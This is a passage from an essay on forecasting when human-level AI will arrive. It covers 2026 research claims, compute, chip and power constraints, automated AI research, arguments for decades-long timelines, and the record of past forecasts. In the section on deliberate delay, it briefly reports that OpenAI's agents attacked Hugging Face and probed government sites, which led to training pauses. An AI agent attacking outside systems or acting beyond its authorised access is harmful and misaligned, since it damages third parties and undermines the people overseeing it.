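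This is a better check than most, because the judges had spent months on the same questions and knew where the difficulties were, though they may have favored their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample, and NeurIPS rejects roughly three in four submissions. If ordinary human papers fail at that rate, two picked at random would both fail 56% of the time. The experiment can't show that the agents are worse than typical researchers, but it gives no sign that they are close to the best. Neither does METR's finding that none of the tests its models designed was useful.

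Neither experiment involved managing people, choosing between ten lines of work or recovering from a wrong decision made a year earlier. A direct test of Oppenheimer's kind of ability would take about as long as the project, unless the machines did most of the work much faster. AI may therefore reach this half of the milestone before there is evidence that it has.

### The research results of 2026

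Other results from 2026 are more impressive, but outsiders have checked some much more thoroughly than others. AI systems have solved some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. These results are fairly secure when the proof is short enough for specialists to read or a computer has verified it. The remaining risk is that someone had already published the answer, since a problem can stay listed as open for years because nobody noticed an old paper. The problems also vary greatly in difficulty, and some had probably attracted little effort.

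In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. It had used the same model for its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This check is extremely reliable for establishing whether a conclusion follows, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the result in the paper and that the result is worth having. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

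If even a modest share of the 722 manuscripts is correct and new, no mathematician could match that output. Wolf's objection would still apply where the model proved conjectures that people had posed. Manuscripts that introduced a concept other mathematicians then adopted would matter more to his argument, but it will take years to find out whether mathematicians adopt any.

The evidence from biology is harder to interpret. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The enzyme system can be real and Claude's analysis useful even if the central idea came from the group. But the dispute is over where that idea came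 from, and coming up with such ideas is what separates an Einstein from a capable assistant. Testing the enzymes in a laboratory can't settle the dispute. That would require a record of what the group told Claude and what Claude added.

### Two dated forecasts

The LEAP panel estimated the chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of these seven problems, and mathematicians have solved one so far. The experts' estimates varied widely, with about 81% in the most confident quarter and about 30% in the least confident.

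If the chance is the same each year from 2025, an 81% chance by 2040 implies a median wait of about six years, and a 30% chance implies about twenty-nine. The sceptical quarter therefore in effect forecast a wait of close to thirty years for one Einstein-level achievement, while the confident quarter expected it in the early 2030s. Both groups answered before OpenAI's claim about Navier–Stokes, the subject of one of the seven problems. Any official verdict will be slow, because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before considering a prize.

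Anthropic made a much bolder prediction in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in an earlier essay that they would also work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, direct experiments and run as millions of copies, like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This description covers much of what Einstein and Oppenheimer stand for.

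Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, made Anthropic's prediction testable. It interprets "powerful AI" as AI that could carry out AI research with almost no human help, do nearly all the remote research work of any one company in most scientific fields, and automate most white-collar work that people can do remotely. If AI is clearly incapable of all three at the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. The paper gives the prediction a 6% chance of coming true.

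He also worked out what would have to happen along the way. By March 2026, AI would succeed at most engineering tasks that take a company's staff a day. By September, it would succeed at most tasks that take them many months, and engineers would work about five times as fast.

The March milestone was roughly on schedule. The author estimated that task horizons on METR's tests should be halved for real work inside a company. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more that month, which implies at least eight hours of real work, a full working day. He had not expected the trend to reach 16 hours until the end of the year. The September milestone looks much less favorable. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up well above his fivefold figure, but METR estimated a much smaller gain in the company's overall progress. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at most research tasks that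 would take a person four to eight hours, so they were far from succeeding at most tasks that take many months.

Progress has therefore been faster than the Redwood analysis predicted and probably slower than Anthropic's prediction requires. The prediction can still come true before July 2027, particularly if AI research speeds up as much as Lifland and colleagues expect, but it would need a very large gain in open-ended research within months. A miss would not be strong evidence against Anthropic's general view. Redwood Research assumes that the company meant a chance of about 50%, and predictions made at 50% should fail half the time. A miss would favor the 6% forecast over the 50% one by a factor of only 1.9, while a success would favor the 50% forecast by a factor of more than eight.

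## Why some forecasters still expect decades

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, think AI has further to go than most of the field does. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about twenty years until AI can do all the work that people now do remotely, with a 30% chance of this happening within ten years. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month that this meant about 2045. Besiroglu's date was about five years, or 20%, sooner.

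The transcript has the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades", which is a decade longer than Erdil's own figure. His estimate of about thirty years was for a different milestone. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he gave a median of 2055 to 2060 for US economic growth exceeding 5% a year.

### Missing abilities and whole jobs

In roughly ten years, the compute used for the largest models grew by nine or ten powers of ten, and Besiroglu counts about one major new ability for every three powers of ten. AI learned to play difficult games, then to use language, then to reason through problems in mathematics and programming. He thinks it may still have to learn to stay coherent over very long tasks, to act independently, and to handle images, sound and text together as people do. Yet he estimates that developers can add only three or four more powers of ten before data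 centers, power plants and chip factories take a sizable share of world output.

The date depends heavily on how many abilities AI still lacks. Suppose each one requires another 1,000-fold increase in compute. Suppose also that compute grows 4.5-fold a year, roughly its rate since 2010, until it has increased about 3,000-fold, and that growth then slows to the 1.9-fold a year that Cotra assumed. Counting from April 2025, AI would gain the first missing ability by late 2029, the second by about 2039 and the third by about 2050.

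Patel objected that developers had turned language models into chatbots, and later into reasoning models, with only about 1% more compute. Besiroglu replied that those steps seemed small only because they built on years of scaling, data collection and engineering. Both could be right, in which case nobody can tell beforehand whether the next ability will need a small addition or another decade of groundwork.

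Lists of what machines can't do have also misled forecasters. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* points out that Frey and Osborne assumed in their 2013 forecast that programmers would have to plan for every contingency, which later methods made unnecessary.

Besiroglu said one thing that would change his mind was a model that could finish an unfamiliar video game released after its training. ARC-AGI-3 tests this on a much smaller scale, using short games without instructions. The best model scored about 0.5% in March 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Commercial games take far longer to finish, but models no longer look far from being able to finish one.

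Erdil's point about jobs has held up better. He says people tend to identify a job with its most visible task. Booking flights takes up little of a travel agent's day, so a machine that books flights doesn't replace the agent. Test scores can mislead in the same way. People who win programming contests are usually good engineers too, but in early 2025 the models that did best on contest problems weren't the ones that helped programmers most.

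This is a good argument against early dates for automating everything, but a weaker one against early dates for large effects. If AI does 90% of a job almost instantly, a person doing the remaining 10% could be up to ten times as productive, even though the job would still be unautomated by Erdil's milestone.

### What Nvidia's revenue implies

No benchmark measures how much of the world's remote work AI can do, so Erdil uses revenue instead. He estimates that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from work they could do remotely. If the chipmaker Nvidia's annual revenue kept growing at its average pace, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years, by 2032 or 2033.

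He expected growth to slow. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but 25 years later it was still below $10 trillion. Nvidia's annualized revenue had also been rising by a fairly constant $20 billion a quarter since early 2023, so its percentage growth was falling. In his preferred forecast, the growth rate drops by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

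The slowdown has not yet appeared. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter ending in July 2026 was $96.2 billion, 106% more than a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). That is an annual rate of about $385 billion, up $198 billion in twelve months, compared with the $80 billion increase the constant trend would have produced. Erdil's method, restarted from $385 billion, gives these dates.

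| Nvidia's growth after July 2026 | When its revenue reaches $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 2032 |
| Doubles in the first year, then the growth rate falls 30% with each doubling | about 2042 |
| Adds $80 billion a year | in about 245 years |

After fifteen months of very fast growth, the range of dates is almost as wide as before, because it depends on whether growth slows. Nvidia's sales are also an imperfect measure of useful work, because its customers buy chips partly with investors' money, hoping for revenue they have not yet earned from AI.

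### Money, chips and power

Physical limits are a better reason to expect a slowdown. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, and warns that some of the causes of that growth will fade.

Money is one limit. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026...* (2026). Four more years of growth at that rate would bring their annual spending to about $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of the current US economy.

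Chip manufacturing is another constraint. In 2025 Patel put AI's share of the most advanced chip production at about 5%. Manufacturers could raise AI chip output twentyfold by making nothing else, but only once. AI chip capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, AI would take up all of this production in two and a half years, or somewhat longer because the chips themselves also improve. Further growth would then depend on better designs and on new factories, which take years to build.

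Power may be the hardest to expand. If chips do 1.4 times as much calculation per watt each year, and the calculation in a training run grows 4.5-fold, the run needs about 3.2 times as much power each year. A one-gigawatt site, about the size of the largest in operation in 2026, would have to grow to roughly 100 gigawatts by 2030, about a fifth of average electricity use in the United States. Developers can spread a run over several sites, but the total demand stays the same.

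Local opposition adds to these problems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites The Economist's count of at least 20 American data-center projects that developers canceled in the first three months of 2026. Cancellations over three years came to $85 billion, only about an eighth of what those four companies planned to spend in 2026.

Once growth slows, each further increase takes much longer.

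| Yearly growth in compute | Years for another thousandfold increase |
|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 4.6 |
| 2-fold | 10 |
| 1.5-fold | 17 |
| 1.3-fold | 26 |

If developers would reach the amount of compute AGI needs in 2034 at the present growth rate, a slowdown to 1.5-fold growth a year in 2030 would delay them until about 2045. A slowdown to 1.3-fold a year would delay them until about 2053. A forecaster can therefore arrive at a date nearly thirty years away without doubting present methods.

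Better algorithms could offset most of the delay. If they continue to cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three each year, effective compute still grows 4.5-fold a year after 2030, and a threshold expected in 2034 slips only to 2037.

However, algorithms may not keep improving at that rate without more compute. Researchers need compute for experiments, and many of their best ideas help only large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula,

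ability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the training compute. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* any further achieves nothing until *T* grows. The real relationship probably lies somewhere between this and full independence, so the threshold in the example would slip by more than three years and less than the full delay.

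### AI research by AI

If AI systems do the research themselves, they might keep improving after chips and money stop growing. Erdil doubts this because he expects a researcher's job to be about as hard to automate as remote work in general, and thinks automated researchers would soon run short of compute and data for their experiments. He still gives about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress speeds up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubles. Other experts are more open to the idea. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) describes a survey in which 23 of 25 said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, which doesn't mean they thought it likely.

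Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the feedback would have to be. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI alone can keep speeding up progress, with no growth in human researchers or compute. It requires that

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in ability from better algorithms > 1.

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives an estimate of the return to research. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. One more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes about 15% more effective compute, which has to come from more efficient algorithms if the hardware stays the same. With a return of 1, research effort must grow as fast as algorithmic efficiency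 to keep progress from slowing, so each extra point of AI ability must add at least 15% to research effort.

The paper's rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, and a 9% gain per point compounds to a factor of four over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is increasing, so the loop could become self-sustaining later.

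Their 15% threshold is uncertain because it depends on estimates of past progress, which vary widely. One estimate they list puts the growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year rather than threefold.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | 32% |

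The loop would already be self-sustaining at 7% but far from it at 32%. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call their numbers very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the central figures in the economists' paper imply that less than a doubling would be enough. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes his reasons: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in ability produces a smaller speed-up, further progress needs exponentially more money and compute, and the rate of progress showed no sign of rising. Naam wrote in September 2026, two months before METR reported the speed-up at Anthropic and attributed perhaps 80% of it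 to AI. That report weakens only the last of his reasons.

The companies' own measurements have risen steeply. Cunningham and colleagues collect several, including some from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces OpenAI's chart of spending on AI agents. Reuters reports another figure in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026).

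| Who measured it | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Up about 8-fold from 2024 to mid-2026 |
| Anthropic | How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 50% for 2025 models, 64% in April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of its AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute spent running coding agents | Up 100-fold in six months, as of July 2026 |
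| OpenAI | Median researcher's daily spending on agents | Near $0 in February 2026, about $600 in late August |
| METR, in a survey of technical workers | Self-reported productivity | 1.4 to 2 times normal |

Most of these figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster they discover things. Engineers who merge eight times as much code may not be making eight times as much progress. Anthropic used its own models to judge how much of the research Claude leads. Workers in METR's survey reported a much smaller gain than Anthropic's engineers did.

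METR has also run an outside test, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1% gain took them about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 of compute each to improve on a recent record. The same money would have paid for a gain of about 4% from human contestants, but the models made only small contributions. However, the record they started from had few easy gains left, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

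Even a self-sustaining loop might raise only some abilities. Suppose training has two necessary parts, each accounting for half the cost, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by slightly less than half, and further improvements to that part save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect a burst of progress like this to stall unless AI also learns to improve the other part. They think abilities whose results can be checked quickly and automatically, such as programming and mathematics, are more likely to accelerate soon than the broader abilities most jobs require. However, a system very good at improving algorithms might find one that learns from little data, and broader abilities could then follow quickly.

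### Whether present methods are enough

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models will not get close to human intelligence, even with more compute. He calls them "not a viable path" to it, Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He argues that text carries too little information about how the physical world behaves. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and their eyes have sent the brain about 10¹⁴ bytes in that time, at two megabytes a second. That is roughly as much data as all the text used to train the largest language models, and almost none of it is written down.

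Current systems also learn from images, video and their own trial and error, so this argument applies less to them than to the models of 2023. If LeCun is right, the date of human-level AI depends on how soon someone develops a better method. In 2024 he said his own alternative would take years, perhaps a decade, so his estimate provides little support for a thirty-year forecast.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, is less dismissive of present methods. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he says that today's agents lack important abilities, including learning continuously from what people tell them. Drawing on his experience with cars, he also says that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the start, and that each further step, to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work.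 If each step took two years, going from 90% to 99.99% would take six, so reliability alone would delay AI by years rather than decades.

Learning from few examples could be harder to solve. In the optimists' plan, as described in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI first automates its own research, where a computer can check the results. It then designs a method that learns as efficiently as people do and so needs little real-world data in other fields. Sceptics object that this method may require a new paradigm, which work on checkable problems won't necessarily produce.

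Toby Ord, whose half-life model of AI reliability predicts very low success on long tasks, gives running a profitable café as an example of a skill AI can't easily practice. An AI learning by trial and error might first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. He compares a superintelligence fresh out of a data center to a brilliant graduate. It could outperform every other applicant for an entry-level job and still lack the experience to run Apple. He estimates that acquiring that experience would take between six months and twenty years, depending on the job. Unlike graduates, copies of an AI could pool what they learn, but they would still have to wait for a recession to happen before they could learn from living through it.

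Physical work further delays any milestone that includes it, such as full automation of labor. Much of what is easy for people is hard for machines, and the reverse, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. A likely reason is that sight and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, whereas evolution has had hardly any time to adapt people to algebra. Robots also learn slowly because each physical attempt takes time and can break something. Simulations help to the extent that they resemble the real world.

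Erdil applies the paradox to office work too. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, he writes, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at online research. He therefore expects AI to need at least as much compute as the brains it replaces. If each human brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, all of them together do about 8 × 10²⁴. Nvidia's data-center chips could do about 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024, the equivalent of four million brains. Erdil calculates that in twenty years, $10 trillion a year would buy more than enough compute to match everyone alive.

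That calculation gives a late date only if growth in AI chip capacity slows. The gap at the end of 2024 was a factor of 2,000, or eleven doublings. Capacity has been doubling about every seven months, and at that rate the gap would close in 2031. Replacing only remote workers would take less capacity, since they are a minority of the world's population.

### Experiments, adoption and Ord's wide range

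The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades even if its abilities improve quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people need time to change organizations and laws, and to test AI in real use, where mistakes can do serious harm. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They also point out that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, so passing the exam is weak evidence that an AI can do the job.

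Experiments take time, however capable the scientist. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, a better scientist can choose a better drug to test but can't shorten the trial. Better choices would still save a great deal of time, because most drugs that enter trials fail.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly forecast adoption, so their estimate of decades is compatible with a much earlier date for the first AGI. Whether slow adoption would also delay AI's abilities depends on how AI can learn most jobs. It would if AI has to learn them by doing them, but if AI can learn them from simulations and records, slow adoption would delay only its effects.

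Ord takes most of these arguments seriously, but his median forecast is still 2038. He gave that year in an interview recorded in July 2026, as his forecast for AI that is capable of taking over the world and has doubled the speed of scientific progress. He stresses that nobody knows how many abilities AI still lacks. It keeps mastering what looked like the last missing ability, and there may be one more or ten. He also expects growth in compute to slow, since companies can redirect existing chip factories to AI only once.

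Ord's 80% range for the arrival of transformative AI runs from about three years to more than a hundred. A smooth curve through these points gives roughly a 30% chance that it takes more than thirty years. But he also says he can't rule out its arrival within nine months. He wants governments to prepare for the whole range, and warns them not to treat "we don't know" as permission to pick whichever date is convenient.

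### Deliberate delay

People may also decide to slow AI down. In August 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until the end of the month (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In September it stopped training its latest models after further incidents (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies and governments to coordinate the speed of development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. People in the industry were still debating the idea in November.

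Pauses of a few weeks hardly affect a forecast. Even a long pause can delay AI by less than the length of the pause if chip production continues. At 3.3-fold growth a year, developers who stopped for two years would restart with eleven times as many chips. A delay of decades would need something like the moratorium Ord favors, which would last until society had a compelling case for lifting it and might also restrict chips.

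Ord thinks that the United States and China could agree on one once their leaders see the danger for themselves. He points to human cloning, which most researchers avoid because they think it is wrong, not because of inspections. But AI has far more money behind it, and President Trump promised in September never to "stifle" it (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

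Forecasts usually leave out deliberate delay. The survey question on high-level machine intelligence and the AI Futures Project's 2027 date both assume there will be none, and a trend line reflects only past delays. Forecasters also have a good reason to exclude political decisions, because governments use forecasts to decide whether to act, and a date that already assumed they would act could persuade them not to.

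An unconditional forecast has to include the possibility of a ban on developing AGI. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2056 if nobody stops it. For their median to be 2056, thirty years from 2026, they would have to give a 37.5% chance to a ban that holds until then, which would bring the overall chance down to 50%.

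## How earlier forecasts turned out

People have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of the dates they named have passed. The best-known early forecasts were far too optimistic. Among more recent forecasts that looked a year or two ahead, some expected too much progress and others too little.

### The optimism of the 1950s and 1960s

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion forty years later. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Muehlhauser (2016) traced these and other early predictions, including four by the mathematician I. J. Good, to their original sources.

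| Year of forecast | What Good expected | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1979 (range 1972 to 1989) | 20 |
| 1962 | A machine that causes an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | A machine far better than any person at all intellectual work | More likely than not by 2000 | up to 35 |
| 1970 | The same | 1994, give or take ten years | 24 |

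In the eleven years from 1959 to 1970, Good's central forecast date moved fifteen years later. His 1970 forecast was for a more capable machine, which may explain part of the change.

Muehlhauser thinks the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers exaggerate it. Simon's most quoted line, from 1960, is that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage he expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence by 1978 at the latest. Minsky denied saying it, and the article is unreliable in other ways. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and a researcher who had spent time with the journalist said he described robot demonstrations he had never seen.

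Other pioneers were much less certain. John McCarthy reportedly founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By 1977 he was saying it would take between five and 500 years and require "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". Of the 67 computer scientists in Michie's 1972 poll, 27% expected adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years and 42% later than that. The fifty years ended in 2022, so the 59% who expected it by then were too optimistic. The rest deserve only modest credit because, as the AI research institute MIRI points out, "more than 50 years" covers everything from several decades to thousands of years.

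Most early papers on AI gave no date at all, and sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to publish one. Some sceptics understood the technical problems well. Muehlhauser found a 1965 critique by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus largely correct about the methods of the day. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that recognizing patterns and translating languages might need a new kind of computer, in which no single component had an easily described function. This is a fair description of a modern neural network. But Shannon did not say when such a machine would reach human ability, and people could foresee that the existing methods would fail without knowing how long better ones would take.

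After about 1973, few experts described human-level AI as likely in the medium term. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. A search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, all of which extrapolated computing power.

### Vinge's thirty years

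In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". The thirty years ended in 2023 without any such machine. However, Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 is still four years away.

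Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop expected computers to match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another thought the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing speed doubled every eighteen months, the smaller gap would take fifteen years to close and the larger one fifty. This 35-year difference is wider than Vinge's forecast range, and it doesn't account for the time needed to develop the software.

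His forecast is also hard to grade because he did not limit it to AI. Computer networks, very close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the brain could also have fulfilled it.

### The cluster around twenty years

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, looked for patterns in a database of 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. The predictions went back to 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

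The forecasts came in many forms, so Stuart Armstrong converted each into a single "median" year. He used the year by which the forecaster gave a 50% chance if there was one, the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the median expert's answer if the source combined several opinions. If someone gave a date only for a weaker machine or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged. Some cases required a judgment call, such as "within thirty years", written in 1993. The median year is 2023 if thirty years is the forecast, but 2008 if thirty years is the end of a range, because 2008 is the midpoint.

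Of 62 expert forecasts, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 forecasts (39%) by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The 15 forecasts that had already failed were spread similarly. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise helped, and concluded that experts and non-experts might be using the same mental shortcuts to choose dates. One explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes the forecaster's work sound important but is unlikely to embarrass them during their career.

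They also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate how long the forecaster would live for 55 forecasts. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the idea.

Small sample sizes weaken the comparison between experts and non-experts. With groups of 62 and 33, the two shares would have to differ by about 20 percentage points to make chance an unlikely explanation. The similarity to failed forecasts doesn't show that the newer ones were wrong, since someone who predicts "twenty years" every year will eventually be right.

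Muehlhauser's main criticism is that the forecasts come from too few circles. Of the 65 individual forecasts he examined in a later version of the collection, about 70% came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a site created by the same institute that had organized the search for forecasts. People with other contacts, for example in machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts.

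### Platt's law

Platt's law is a well-known joke that strong AI (roughly, human-level AI) is always thirty years away. Yudkowsky states it in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, crediting the writer Charles Platt, and uses it to criticize Cotra's 2020 forecast, which pointed to about 2050. Vinge had cited Platt for the weaker claim that AI enthusiasts had been making predictions like Vinge's for thirty years. Yudkowsky suspects that Vinge's own "within thirty years" deliberately referred to the joke.

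Thirty years comes up often. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave roughly that figure in 2012 and 2013, and so did Cotra. But if the law were true, the predicted date would move one year later every year. The AI Impacts surveys are a good test because they repeated the same question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The table compares their results with two hypothetical forecasts, one that is always 45 years away, as the surveys' forecast was in 2016, and one that stays at 2061.

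| Survey | If always 45 years away | If always 2061 | Actual median year | Actual years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2061 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2067 | 2061 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 |
| 2023 | 2068 | 2061 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2069 | 2061 | 2042 | 18 |

By 2024 the median forecast date was 27 years earlier than if it had stayed 45 years away. The forecast horizon fell below thirty years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and kept falling. The horizon for full automation of labor fell from 122 years to 74 but was never close to thirty.

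Some individual forecasters don't fit Platt's law either. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has consistently predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, so his predicted date gets a year closer every year. The law may describe what sounds reasonable to someone making a single forecast, but researchers' forecasts since 2016 have not followed it.

### Forecasts that have come due

Short-range forecasts give a more useful record because people can check them soon. The 2025 AI Digest survey asked for predictions of results at the end of that year. Epoch AI counted 421 forecasters, mostly people early in their careers who expected human-level machines soon.

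| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts' baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
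| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Flaws in SWE-bench Verified may explain part of that last error. Epoch AI estimated the benchmark's error rate at 5 to 10%. But OpenAI later audited 138 problems that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those problems make up about 16% of the whole set, so even a model that solved every problem correctly might not have been able to score 88%.

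Forecasters underestimated revenue the most. Many expected the companies' combined revenue to double or triple. The starting figure was several months old, and combined revenue was probably about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Tripling from that corrected figure would have given $19.2 billion, far below the actual result, which was 4.8 times the starting level.

Participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the forecasters clearly underestimated how much models could help people without specialist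 training to make CBRN weapons.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was similarly surprised in spring 2026. It forecast the longest task horizon at 80% success that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. In eighteen days, the record had risen by 84% of the increase that the median expert expected over more than eight months. METR had tested that model in March, so the panelists' error was partly about capabilities that already existed.

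The same experts gave 2030 as the median year for reaching eight hours at 80% success, and superforecasters gave 2028. Reaching eight hours from 3.1 hours takes only 1.4 doublings, or about ten months even at the slower rate of seven months per doubling. The experts' date therefore implies that progress will slow sharply, and METR's measurements should show fairly soon whether it does.

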